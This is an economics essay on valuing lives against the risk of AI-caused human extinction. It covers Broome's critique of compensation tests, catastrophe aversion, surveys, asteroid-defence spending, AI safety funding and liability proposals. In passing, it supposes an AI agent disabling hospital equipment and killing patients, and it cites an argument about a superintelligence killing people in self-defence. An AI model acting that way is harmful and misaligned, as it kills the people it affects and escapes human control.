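The *Journal of Public Economics* published three replies to Broome in 1979, including Williams (1979), *A note on 'trying to value a life'*. James Buchanan and Roger Faith, quoted in Usher (1985), *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, answered that one project is better for everybody than another only if there is "expressed or revealed unanimity of all persons affected". On this view, if everyone agrees to a gamble beforehand, the losers' fate does not show that the agreement was a mistake. Usher sides with them against Broome. But unanimity is much harder to achieve than a positive sum of money values, and an agency that has asked nobody cannot appeal to it.

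Jones-Lee (1979), in *Trying to value a life*, attacks the assumption that money is worthless to someone who dies. People with dependants care what they leave behind, so he thinks Broome made a paradox out of extreme cases with little bearing on the real world. Linnerooth accepts the criticism but thinks its importance is a matter of degree. She thinks it unclear whether the wish to leave money would outweigh the wish to live, especially for someone who believes their family needs their emotional support more than their money. Feldman (1997), in *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, gives the example of a man who consumes $25,000, cares a great deal about his heirs and has a VSL of $5 million. He would need an extra $67.5 million for them before he was indifferent between living and dying. His desire to leave money makes the compensation finite, but it is more than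 13 times his VSL.

Linnerooth agrees with Broome that money is a poor measure of serious threats to life, but thinks Broome goes too far in rejecting all valuation before the event. If the risk is small, people will almost certainly live to spend their money, so the amount they would pay is a fair guide to the welfare at stake.

In his 2022 lecture *How to value a person's life*, Broome says that a risk of death is bad in proportion to its probability, but the compensation people require for it rises faster than the probability does. He still objects to adding up these amounts, but accepts that they contain useful information about how people value their lives. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (2024), he uses expected utility to show that, among similar people, saving a person whom nobody can yet identify is worth as much as saving a known one. He treats fairness, which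 may still favour the known person, as a separate consideration.

### What changes when everyone dies?

If Broome's box held the result of an AI launch, its list would name either nobody or everybody. This removes much of the unfairness in his examples. When a clinic closes, healthy people gain because a few others don't know they are ill, but nobody would survive an extinction to gain from other people's ignorance. A government that approves a project with 340 unknown victims knows that people will die, while one that permits a one-in-a-million risk of extinction does not. In all but one case in a million, everyone who receives compensation for the AI risk will live to enjoy it.

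Buchanan and Faith's reply is stronger here for the same reason, provided everyone has actually agreed. But people disagree about the danger, children cannot consent, and those who gain least from AI have the most reason to refuse. Buchanan and Faith's principle supports asking people, as Häggström recommends, more than it supports adding up estimates of what they might have said.

Jones-Lee's reply does not work for extinction. A father who dies in a factory accident can leave his compensation to his children, but in an extinction the children die as well. Money is then worthless to the dead, so the extreme case that Jones-Lee set aside applies.

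After an ordinary disaster, a court can order a company to compensate the injured and the bereaved, and that prospect gives companies a reason to take care. Extinction would leave no company, court or claimants, so the gainers must pay any compensation early enough for people to spend it, before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The WTA figures in the table describe payments of this kind. If we judge by outcomes, as Broome wanted in 1978, the test could never approve a technology that carries even a tiny chance of extinction, because no money could make good the loss.

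Broome's argument has less force against mitigation spending, which saves lives instead of taking them. The people who pay for it are alive when they pay, and they would give only a finite amount. If some pay more than the safety is worth to them, others can compensate them. The problem arises when a government uses the same calculation to decide that a dangerous AI is worth having.

### Two flaws in the test itself

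Even when nobody dies, the Kaldor–Hicks test can contradict itself. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that two situations can each count as an improvement on the other. Suppose Ann prefers wine and Bob prefers bread. In the first situation, Ann has two loaves and Bob has one bottle. In the second, Ann has one loaf and Bob has two bottles. Moving from the first to the second passes the test because Bob could then trade his two bottles for Ann's loaf. Ann would have two bottles instead of two loaves, and Bob would have a loaf instead of a bottle, so both would be better off than before the move. Moving back also passes, because Ann could then trade her two loaves for Bob's bottle, and both would again be better off than before the move.

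Ann and Bob would trade if they could, but Scitovsky reversals can also occur in well-functioning markets when a change alters which goods are plentiful. Scitovsky suggested approving a change only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that this rule can produce a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A.

The large gap between WTP and WTA creates the opposite problem. In the example of the $50 trillion AI with payments within the year, the companies cannot afford to buy the public's permission to proceed, but if they already had the right to proceed, the public could not afford to buy them out. Neither change passes the compensation test, so whichever situation already exists stays in place.

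Boadway's paradox is that the gainers may be unable to fully compensate the losers even when the sum of money values is positive. The town's filter passed because the untaxed residents had enough money to repay the taxed ones at existing prices, but Robin Boadway pointed out in 1974 that a transfer can itself change prices. Suppose an AI enriches its owners and puts millions of people out of work, and each of them would need $50,000 to be as well off as before at today's rents. If they all received the money and bid for the same homes, rents would rise and $50,000 would no longer be enough. A $10 tax for safety research would barely affect prices, so the problem matters mainly for decisions that would remake the economy, such as whether to adopt the AI.

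Harsanyi's sum avoids these problems. It gives each option one number, so two options cannot each rank above the other, and rankings cannot form a cycle. It does not depend on who holds the entitlement or on what money could buy after a transfer. It counts death as a finite loss of utility, so no one has to compensate the dead. The linear rule that fails for money holds for welfare, because a 1 percent risk reduces expected utility by exactly ten times as much as a 0.1 percent risk.

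But a planner then has to compare one person's welfare with another's, which the Kaldor–Hicks test was designed to avoid. In the $50 trillion AI example, the 1 percent risk lowers each American's expected utility by 1.8 units. If everyone received an equal share of the money over 40 years, about $3,700 a year, each would gain about 2.5 units, and a planner who weighted everyone equally would approve the AI. If 1 percent of the population received all of it, the average gain would be 0.8 units, and the same planner would reject it.

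## Is everyone dying at once no worse than the same number of separate deaths?

Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people at random this year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion. Each causes 8,000 expected deaths, so adding up money and adding up welfare both count them as equally bad. Some people think the second is worse because it is a catastrophe, while others think it is better because nobody ends up worse off than anyone else. A planner who acts on either view will sometimes choose an option that raises each person's risk of death. A more serious problem for the sum is that extinction would also end many things that 8,000 separate deaths would leave intact.

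At a VSL of $10 million, removing either hazard is worth $80 billion. Harsanyi's theorem also ranks them equally, without using money. Each person's chance of dying is the same under both hazards, so people who care only about their own survival are indifferent between them, and by Harsanyi's third premise the planner must be too. If the 8,000 victims were instead the residents of one known town, people's prospects would differ, but the hazards would still count equally as long as everyone had the same weight and the same welfare to lose. Since the two methods share this assumption, their agreement is not evidence for it.

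### Is a catastrophe worse than its expected deaths?

Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call a planner catastrophe averse if, between two risks with the same expected deaths, the planner prefers the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. Their example is the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. If every flight has the same small chance of crashing, flying separately leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged. It nearly doubles the chance that at least one of them dies, but makes it far less likely that both do.

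They also quote Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population. He thinks the government should prioritize the second, because losing 200 million people would be much more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200.

A utilitarian can agree with Sunstein about the cost. If so many people died, the survivors might also lose their hospitals, food supply and government, and an analyst should add those welfare losses to the sum. A country that loses both its leaders also loses more than two lives. Once the analyst has counted these effects, there is no obvious reason to add a charge because the deaths happened together. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people because they worry that a disaster for one generation will prevent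 later ones from existing. If the analysis already includes those later generations in the population, he regards the appeal as an illusion.

Someone who still wants to charge extra needs a rule for how much. Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed one. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, their rule gives an outcome with n survivors the value

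(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε.

When ε is a small positive number, each death matters more than the one before. If ε is one in 8 billion, the chance of extinction counts about 1.7 times as much as the 8,000 certain deaths. If ε is three in 8 billion, it counts 6.4 times as much. But if ε is 0.01, a world with 500 survivors counts as more than 99 percent as good as a world with 8 billion people. The rule therefore gives a moderate answer about extinction only if ε is adjusted to the size of the population.

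Even the mildest of these versions conflicts with what people would choose for themselves. A planner who used it would let about 13,700 random people die to remove the one-in-a-million chance of extinction. This would raise everyone's risk of death from 1 in a million to 1.7 in a million, so people who care about their own survival would object. The value of saving one person would also depend on how many others were alive, even if the decision didn't affect those others. Rheinberger and Treich report that many scholars consider this a flaw.

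### Is it fairer if everyone shares the same fate?

The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft. One of the aircraft is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a one-in-four chance that they all die, but almost no chance that any of them has to mourn the others. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to fly together. A utilitarian would agree, because grief lowers welfare and so counts in the total. By the same reasoning, 8,000 scattered deaths are somewhat worse than the chance of extinction, since extinction would leave nobody to grieve.

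Fairness could matter even if nobody grieves. Rheinberger and Treich use three options for Ann and Bob, each decided by a coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Both live | Both die |
| Lottery | Ann lives, Bob dies | Bob lives, Ann dies |
| Fixed choice | Ann lives, Bob dies | Ann lives, Bob dies |

The lottery and the fixed choice each have one expected death, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights ranks them equally. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), the economist Peter Diamond objected that the lottery is better because it gives Bob a fair chance. His objection conflicts with Harsanyi's second premise, that the planner follows expected utility theory. Both options end with one person alive and one dead, so a planner who cares only about outcomes, and not about who gets which, has no reason to prefer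 either.

One reply is that Diamond's planner could never stop tossing coins. If the coin comes up heads, the planner must again choose between saving Ann and holding a lottery, and the lottery again looks fairer. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal answer that the planner may take the past into account, and Bob has already had his chance. Broome replies that if having had a fair chance is good for Bob, it should be part of Bob's utility. Harsanyi's sum then favours the lottery without any change to the rule. In any case, Diamond's objection applies to the 8,000 deaths only if the victims are a known group, because if they are random, everyone has the same chance of dying under both hazards.

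Ralph Keeney showed that fairness can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. Suppose Ann has a 10 percent risk of dying and Bob has none. If a planner instead gives each of them an independent 5 percent risk, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.1. But the chance that both die rises from zero to 0.25 percent, and the chance that neither dies rises from 90 to 90.25 percent. Making the risks more equal therefore makes the possible death tolls more spread out. A catastrophe-averse planner who looks only at the number of deaths would rather leave the whole risk with Ann. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney proved that any planner who judges outcomes by the number of deaths and prefers equal risks must also prefer more spread-out death tolls.

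Such a planner would choose the one-in-a-million chance of extinction over 8,000 certain deaths, even if both hazards threatened everyone equally. This is an odd result to derive from fairness. It happens because the planner can see only how many people die, not how the risk was shared. A utilitarian avoids the conflict by giving every death the same weight and, like Broome, counting any unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich add in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that Keeney assumed independent risks, which limits how much his result applies to real catastrophes. In an extinction, the risks are perfectly correlated.

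### Fleurbaey's case for a shared fate

Fleurbaey looks at how equal people are after the risk has resolved. For each possible outcome, he finds the level of welfare that would be just as good as that outcome if everybody had it, and he takes the expected value of these levels. One version of his rule averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. If living has a utility of 1 and dying 0, an outcome where one of two people lives has an average of 0.5, which squares to 0.25. The lottery for Ann and Bob is worth 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. The shared fate is worth 1 if both live and 0 if both die, or 0.5 on average, so it is better under this rule.

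Under this version, in a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 certain deaths lower the value of the world by two parts in a million, while a one-in-a-million chance of extinction lowers it by one part in a million. If preventing the 8,000 deaths is worth $80 billion, removing the chance of extinction is worth $40 billion. Fleurbaey admits that it is less intuitive to find a hazard more acceptable because it kills either everybody or nobody, but he attributes this to the illusion about catastrophes.

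Fleurbaey's rule breaks Harsanyi's third premise. Suppose Ann and Bob can either each have a utility of 2 for certain or toss a coin that gives one of them 4 and the other 0. Both are indifferent before the toss, but only because they don't know who will lose, as in Broome's example of the sealed box. Fleurbaey therefore thinks a planner need not defer to them. When everyone will share the same fate, there is no unknown loser, and he thinks the planner should follow people's own preferences about risk.

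The utilitarian's best reply uses an example from Fleurbaey's own paper. The table gives utilities, with small margins added to make the comparisons strict.

| Option | Ann, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, heads | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both play safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann gambles alone | 4.01 | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| Both share a gamble | 2.99 | 0.99 | 2.99 | 0.99 |

Ann's solo gamble has an expected utility of 2.01 and does not affect Bob, so it seems better than playing safe. The shared gamble has an expected utility of only 1.99 for each of them, so it seems worse than playing safe. Ann's gamble should then be better than the shared one. But whichever way the coin lands, a planner who cares about equality prefers the result of the shared gamble, because it leaves the two equal and total utility is only 0.03 lower. The planner has to give up one of these judgements. Fleurbaey proves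 that only a weighted sum of expected utilities can satisfy all the principles behind these judgements, and he calls this a "quite serious challenge" to his approach.

Fleurbaey gives up the judgement that Bob is irrelevant to Ann's choice, so whether people today should take a risk can depend on how well off their dead ancestors were. He finds this less strange than it sounds, since it seems worse to risk falling below earlier generations' standard of living. But his planner also overrides people's interest in their own survival, much as a catastrophe-averse planner does. Under the square-root version, the planner would accept a 1.9-in-a-million risk of extinction to save 8,000 random people, even though that trade nearly doubles everyone's chance of dying.

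### What people prefer when deaths come together

Most people do not seem to be catastrophe averse. Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show the opposite preference, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people considered 25 to 30 deaths on the London Underground. Two thirds thought separate accidents would be worse than a single accident with the same toll, and a fifth thought the single accident would be worse.

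Some of these results may have more to do with fairness between groups than with catastrophes. In a study by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, people had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone an equal dose, which would leave each islander with a 10 percent risk of death, or give it all to the northerners, which would leave them with a 5 percent risk and the southerners with 15 percent. Ten people would die on average either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, and across the study people nearly always chose the option they considered fairer.

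Small changes in the question can also reverse the answer. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatened 600 people, and participants chose between a certain 400 deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die. When the options were described as deaths, 78 percent chose the gamble, but 72 percent chose the certain outcome when the same options were described as lives saved. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982) compared sacrificing one unidentified person in a group of 100 with giving each of them an independent 1 percent risk of death. Of the 118 participants, 100 approved of the sacrifice, but when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks.

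A utilitarian can reasonably refuse to adjust the sum for preferences this unstable. Most of the questions also involved fewer than 1,000 people, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would judge a disaster that killed everyone.

### What extinction ends besides lives

A worker who dies in an accident usually leaves behind a family, colleagues who can finish the work, and a community that shares the worker's language and customs. VSLs estimated from wages reflect the risk of this kind of death. Extinction would end the families, projects and cultures as well.

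Both sums could include these losses in principle. If Ann cares whether her work outlives her, extinction is worse for her than her own death, so she is no longer indifferent between the two hazards. Harsanyi's sum would then treat extinction as worse, and so would the money sum if it used what Ann would pay to prevent extinction instead of a VSL from the labour market. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to count altruistic willingness to pay could capture part of the difference. Adding what parents would pay to protect their children could count the children's lives twice, because the total already includes them. That problem does not arise for a language or a tradition, which the total leaves out. Chevalier raises the opposite possibility, that the public regards extinction as less costly than the sum of the individual deaths.

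The sum over living people also leaves out everyone who might be born later. Bostrom has put humanity's potential at 10 million billion future lives or more. If those lives count as much as present ones, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 billion lives instead of 8,000. Jones's figure nearly doubled when he added one future generation. But Shulman and Thornley note that many people deny that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those lives never began. Chevalier cites the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö as evidence that philosophers disagree about whether extinction is bad. Someone who doubts that extinction itself is bad can still want to prevent the deaths of the people now alive.

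### How bad do people think extinction is?

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested a way to tell whether someone thinks extinction is bad mainly because of the people it kills. Schubert, Caviola and Faber adapted it for a survey in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. Those participants then judged which step was worse, the one from no catastrophe to 80 percent dead or the one from 80 percent dead to everyone dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second step as finding extinction uniquely bad.

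Schubert and colleagues randomly gave participants different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a long and extremely happy future for humanity if it survived.

| Version | Uniquely bad, Britain | Uniquely bad, United States |
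|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23 percent | 19 percent |
| Zebras | 44 percent | 35 percent |
| Sterility | 47 percent | 29 percent |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 percent | 39 percent |
| Happy future | 77 percent | 67 percent |

The first step is also worse under the sum, because it involves four times as many deaths as the second. But the majority who chose the first step in the version without a prompt may not think all deaths count equally. Someone who gives each death in the last fifth of humanity three times the weight of an earlier death would still choose the first step. To choose the second, a participant has to give those last deaths more than four times the weight, or care about something besides deaths.

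Many participants evidently care about something other than the number of deaths once they think about it. In the sterility version nobody dies, so the sum of VSLs is zero, yet 83 percent of the British participants ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best. The higher shares for the last two versions suggest that people often overlook the future unless someone mentions it, though participants could also have taken the reminder as a hint about the right answer. Schubert and colleagues also put the question, without a prompt, to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, and 86 percent of them found extinction uniquely bad.

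A newer survey, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), asked people in the United States and China about extinction within the next 100 years. About 70 percent in each country thought it would be bad, and 6 to 9 percent thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. A sum of VSLs leaves out the first two.

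People's answers about priorities are harder to reconcile with any method that adds up lives. In one American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent but thought the chance would have to be 30 percent for reducing it to be the top priority. With 8 billion people, a 30 percent chance means 2.4 billion expected deaths.

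To make the scale clearer, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median probability they required for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but did not significantly change how they prioritised extinction against other issues. Analysts therefore cannot use the probabilities from such surveys to work out how much extra weight people would put on extinction.

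## Do governments spend as if the sum were right?

The United States spends far less on extinction risks than the sum would justify. Chevalier estimates that its spending on asteroid defence implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure in Jones's model. Donors expect to give about $1.9 billion to AI safety in 2026, less than a fiftieth of the $100 billion a year that Jones considers easy to justify. But low spending is weak evidence against the sum, because a country can value its citizens' lives highly and still leave others to deal with a shared danger.

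### Chevalier's asteroid test

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90 percent of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which in 2022 changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city. Chevalier works out what value of life would make sense of the programme's cost:

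- An asteroid that could bring down civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years, a yearly chance of 1.4 in a million.
- A city-killer strikes about once in 20,000 years. The United States covers 2 percent of the Earth's surface, so its yearly chance of being hit is 1 in a million.
- The total is 2.4 in a million a year, or 24 in a million over ten years.
- If NASA's work halved the risk, it removed 12 in a million, or 1.2 in 100,000.
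- 1.2/100,000 × 340 million people = 4,080 expected lives.
- $3 billion ÷ 4,080 = $735,000 per life, or roughly $0.75 million.

She describes the halving as a "back-of-the envelope guess". If the programme removed 5 percent of the risk instead of 50, the implied value would be about $7.5 million and the gap would disappear. DART moved an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, but that doesn't show that NASA could move a much larger one. The $3 billion is also a rough and deliberately generous figure.

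Chevalier also counts a strike on one American city as killing all 340 million Americans. Without the city-killers, the programme saves about 2,430 expected lives, at $1.2 million each. But she makes the implied value too high by counting only Americans and only ten years of benefit, although she assumes that the reduction is permanent. If a civilisation-ending asteroid would kill everyone, counting the whole world lowers the cost to about $50,000 per life.

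A low cost per life saved does not by itself show that a government places a low value on lives. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026), in *Behind Every Number is a Person*, estimates that Americans spend $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, but it doesn't mean Americans value their lives at only $1.2 million. Airbags are a bargain, and asteroid defence could be one too. Chevalier infers value from cost by assuming constant returns, meaning that each further dollar would remove as much risk as the last. In that case, Congress passed up more safety at the same low price. She acknowledges that the implied value is higher if further dollars would have achieved less.

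Chevalier still thinks spending on asteroid defence is probably low, and the public seems to want the programme. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9 percent of American adults opposed it, and 60 percent thought it should be NASA's highest priority. One of her explanations is that people regard extinction as less costly than the sum of the individual deaths. Another is that they care about it but cannot judge small probabilities, and so put little pressure on politicians. This problem is worse for AI, because voters have no agreed probability to judge a budget against. When she wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had maintained funding for planetary defence in the 2026 budgets but cut spending on AI risk.

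### A benefit that no country can keep to itself

Chevalier's remaining explanation is that countries rely on others to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States. Its VSL is also about half as high, so both fall short of the benchmark to a similar degree. Other countries spend almost nothing.

Deflecting an asteroid is worth just as much to Americans if it also saves foreigners, so the sum is still the most the United States should pay. How much it should actually pay depends on what other countries will do. Suppose a research programme costs $20 billion and is worth $30 billion to Americans and $25 billion to Europeans. Either government would be right to fund it alone. But the United States comes out $10 billion ahead if it pays and $30 billion ahead if Europe pays, so it has a reason to wait, and Europe does too. If both wait, the programme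 goes unfunded, even though both governments value their citizens' lives at the full VSL.

Cooperation would remove the reason to wait and, as Thornley told Ord, make larger programmes worthwhile. On the OECD's income-adjusted values, Americans account for 13 percent of the worldwide total, so a programme that returns 13 cents per dollar to the United States breaks even for the world. Countries already cooperate to some extent on asteroid defence. Europe's Hera mission, launched in 2024, will inspect the asteroid that DART struck, and American scientists are taking part.

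If the United States restricts AI development, Chevalier warns, countries that need the economic benefits more may speed up rather than wait, undoing some of the reduction in risk. The national sum is then small because r is small, however high the VSL. AI companies face the same problem, which Jones calls a prisoner's dilemma in the interview with Gilson. Each lab reasons that the danger will arrive whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders say that the race between labs and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. A restriction that would achieve little in one country could therefore be effective if countries agreed to slow down together, and they would also share the cost.

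### Spending on AI safety

Private money for AI safety is growing fast. The largest funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The donors listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the bulletin's figures are estimates, and its totals count some money twice because donors fund one another.

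| | Dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for AI safety, 2025 | 0.57 billion | 0.002 percent |
| Grants for AI safety, expected in 2026 | 1.85 billion | 0.006 percent |
| Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI | 1 billion | 0.003 percent |
| Jones's modest recommendation | 100 billion | 0.3 percent |
| Jones's average across simulations | 2.5 trillion | 8.1 percent |

The grants exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety research. If the companies spent five times as much as the donors, the total would still be only about $11 billion. Public spending on safety is hard to isolate. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund for alignment research worth just over £27 million, but part of that comes from companies and private donors. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* counts $7.2 billion in federal AI contracts, but that covers AI work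 of every kind. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies look set to invest around $800 billion this year, which is more than 400 times the grants. It also cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will reach 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026, the same share as Jones's quick estimate of what should be spent on safety.

Donors are thus already spending more on AI than Shulman and Thornley budgeted for it. At $10 million per life, the benefit to Americans alone justifies this year's grants if they lower the probability of extinction by one in 1.8 million. Jones's model, with its units matched, implies no shortfall in spending if the risk is 1 percent and an enormous one if it is 10 percent. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) describes a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly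 severe disempowerment at 10 percent or higher, and 72 percent wanted safety research to have more priority.

More money might not buy much more safety right away. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff at Coefficient Giving say that recruiting people for new projects takes far more of their time per dollar than making their older kinds of grants, and that they closed one call for applications to free up staff. This is a reason to increase spending gradually.

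### American cost-benefit rules since 2025

US agencies do apply the VSL to some rare disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one to value the radiation doses that a reactor accident might cause, then multiplies that value by the accident's probability. The Department of Homeland Security often can't estimate the probability of a terrorist attack, so it calculates how much a rule would have to lower the risk for its benefits to cover its cost. An agency could treat AI the same way. But agencies use these methods to evaluate regulations, and Congress does not have to use them when it decides how much to spend on asteroids or AI research.

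US rules have become less favourable to preventing distant catastrophes. In February 2025 the White House budget office restored its 2003 guidance, replacing a 2 percent discount rate with rates of 3 and 7 percent. At 7 percent, a dollar of benefit ten years away is worth 51 cents today, compared with 82 cents at 2 percent. Using 2 percent instead of 7 would raise the value of Shulman and Thornley's package in their cautious case from $646 billion to about $1.04 trillion. An executive order of January 2025 also required agencies to repeal ten rules for every new one and to keep the net cost of new rules below zero that year. A safety rule can therefore pass a cost-benefit test and still exceed an agency's limit on costs.

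EPA went further in January 2026, when it decided to stop pricing the lives saved by its rules on soot and ozone. If uncertainty rules out pricing deaths from soot, which researchers have studied for decades, it also rules out pricing deaths from AI. Homeland Security's method is a better response to uncertainty because it shows how large an effect a measure needs to be worthwhile, without requiring an estimate of the actual effect.

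### Courts, taxes and insurance

No court could collect damages after an extinction, so the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts charge for the risk earlier, by awarding punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller accident that could have been far worse. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital's equipment, killing ten patients, and a court finds that the developer's conduct also carried a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, compensation for the ten deaths is $100 million. The chance of extinction adds 340 expected American deaths, or $3.4 billion in punitive damages. The prospect of such damages would give the company a reason to prevent disasters it could never pay for.

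The court would have to choose a probability, and expert witnesses' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. The developer might also be unable to pay. Weil has separately argued that developers should have to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their judgement of the danger. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants official estimates of AI losses. The federal government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers can price a disaster that leaves claimants alive, but they have no reason to set money aside for extinction, so covering it would require combining their estimates with something like Weil's damages.

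Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI systems. Raising $100 billion would take an eighth of the $800 billion that the cloud companies are investing, and raising 1 percent of GDP, about $310 billion, would take almost two fifths. A tax that large would slow AI development as well as fund research, so it would affect both the danger and the benefits.

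Some proposals avoid putting a price on lives. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project proposes reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, and setting a monthly ceiling on risk. Regulators would need an estimate of the probability of catastrophe to enforce that ceiling, but would not need a VSL.

### The public argument in autumn 2026

In September 2026, warnings from current and former Anthropic employees brought extinction risk into the general news. Wolfers responded on 23 September with "How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?", which applied the reasoning behind airbags to AI. If each life saved is valued at $10 million, airbags produce $50 billion of benefits at a cost of $6 billion. He later said that "nobody calls airbags a war on driving". Drawing on Jones, he thinks the United States could conservatively spend 1 percent of GDP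 a year on AI safety.

Researchers have no count of the lives saved by AI safety spending, as they do for airbags. To break even, spending $310 billion would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000. To be as cost-effective as airbags, it would have to lower it by about 0.08 points. Wolfers's producer also noted that a car drives just as well with airbags, while safety measures might make AI less useful.

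A follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (Wolfers, 2026), argues that people should be more comfortable with investors losing money on AI, because trillions are small beside stakes measured in quadrillions or quintillions. Quadrillions match the sum, since American lives alone come to $3.4 quadrillion. Reaching a quintillion dollars the same way takes 100 billion lives at $10 million each, which means counting people not yet born. But these totals only put a value on changes in risk, so losing trillions is worthwhile only if it makes extinction sufficiently less likely.

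Some critics think the danger is too remote. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. Even if he is right, delaying a benefit by three years lowers its value by only 18 percent at a 7 percent discount rate. He makes a stronger case against a unilateral pause, arguing that companies need a lead over their rivals to take costly precautions, and that a pause by the leaders would let less careful companies catch up.

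In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) considers nuclear war a far greater extinction risk than AI, and thinks that executives who believe their own warnings should shut their companies down. He adds that a smaller AI catastrophe would almost certainly destroy the company responsible. That gives companies some reason to be careful, but not enough, because a company that would go bankrupt after causing a thousand deaths has nothing more to lose if everyone dies. And even if nuclear war is the larger risk, AI safety can still be a good use of money, since spending on the two should be compared by how much risk each dollar removes.

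In Gans (2026), *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Daron Acemoglu argues that labs may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, and that this changes which dangers and policies deserve attention. Joshua Gans, writing after the conference where Jones presented his paper, argued that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that nobody does so because AI is too valuable. He inferred that people would not threaten something so valuable, so a superintelligence would have no need to kill them. His argument covers only an AI that kills in self-defence. The high value of AI to its makers and users also doesn't show that society has weighed the danger, because most of the people at risk are not party to the deal between them.

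The economist Tyler Cowen challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that these people have mostly advised investors to buy, because they expect AI to be transformative before it is dangerous. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so we can learn little from rising share prices about what people would pay to prevent extinction.

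### Does low spending count against the sum?

Economists can trust workers' choices of job when they infer the VSL and still dismiss governments' choices of budget, because budgets are much poorer evidence of what people would pay. A worker who takes a dangerous job receives the extra pay, bears the risk and has some idea how many colleagues have died. Members of Congress spend other people's money on a danger that no voter has experienced and that another country might deal with.

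Governments have neglected dangers much more visible than AI extinction. The economist John Quiggin (2026) recalls in *The red flag (not that one)* that Britain abolished its speed limit for cars in 1931. By 1934 cars were killing more than 7,000 people a year, about 70 percent of them pedestrians and cyclists, although barely a tenth of households owned a car. In 1935 Britain set a new limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, this time enforcing it, and road deaths fell by more than 10 percent in the first year. The 1931 policy reflected the influence of motorists, not the value pedestrians put on their lives. Britain could correct its mistake after thousands of deaths, but a government that underspends on preventing extinction may not get another chance.

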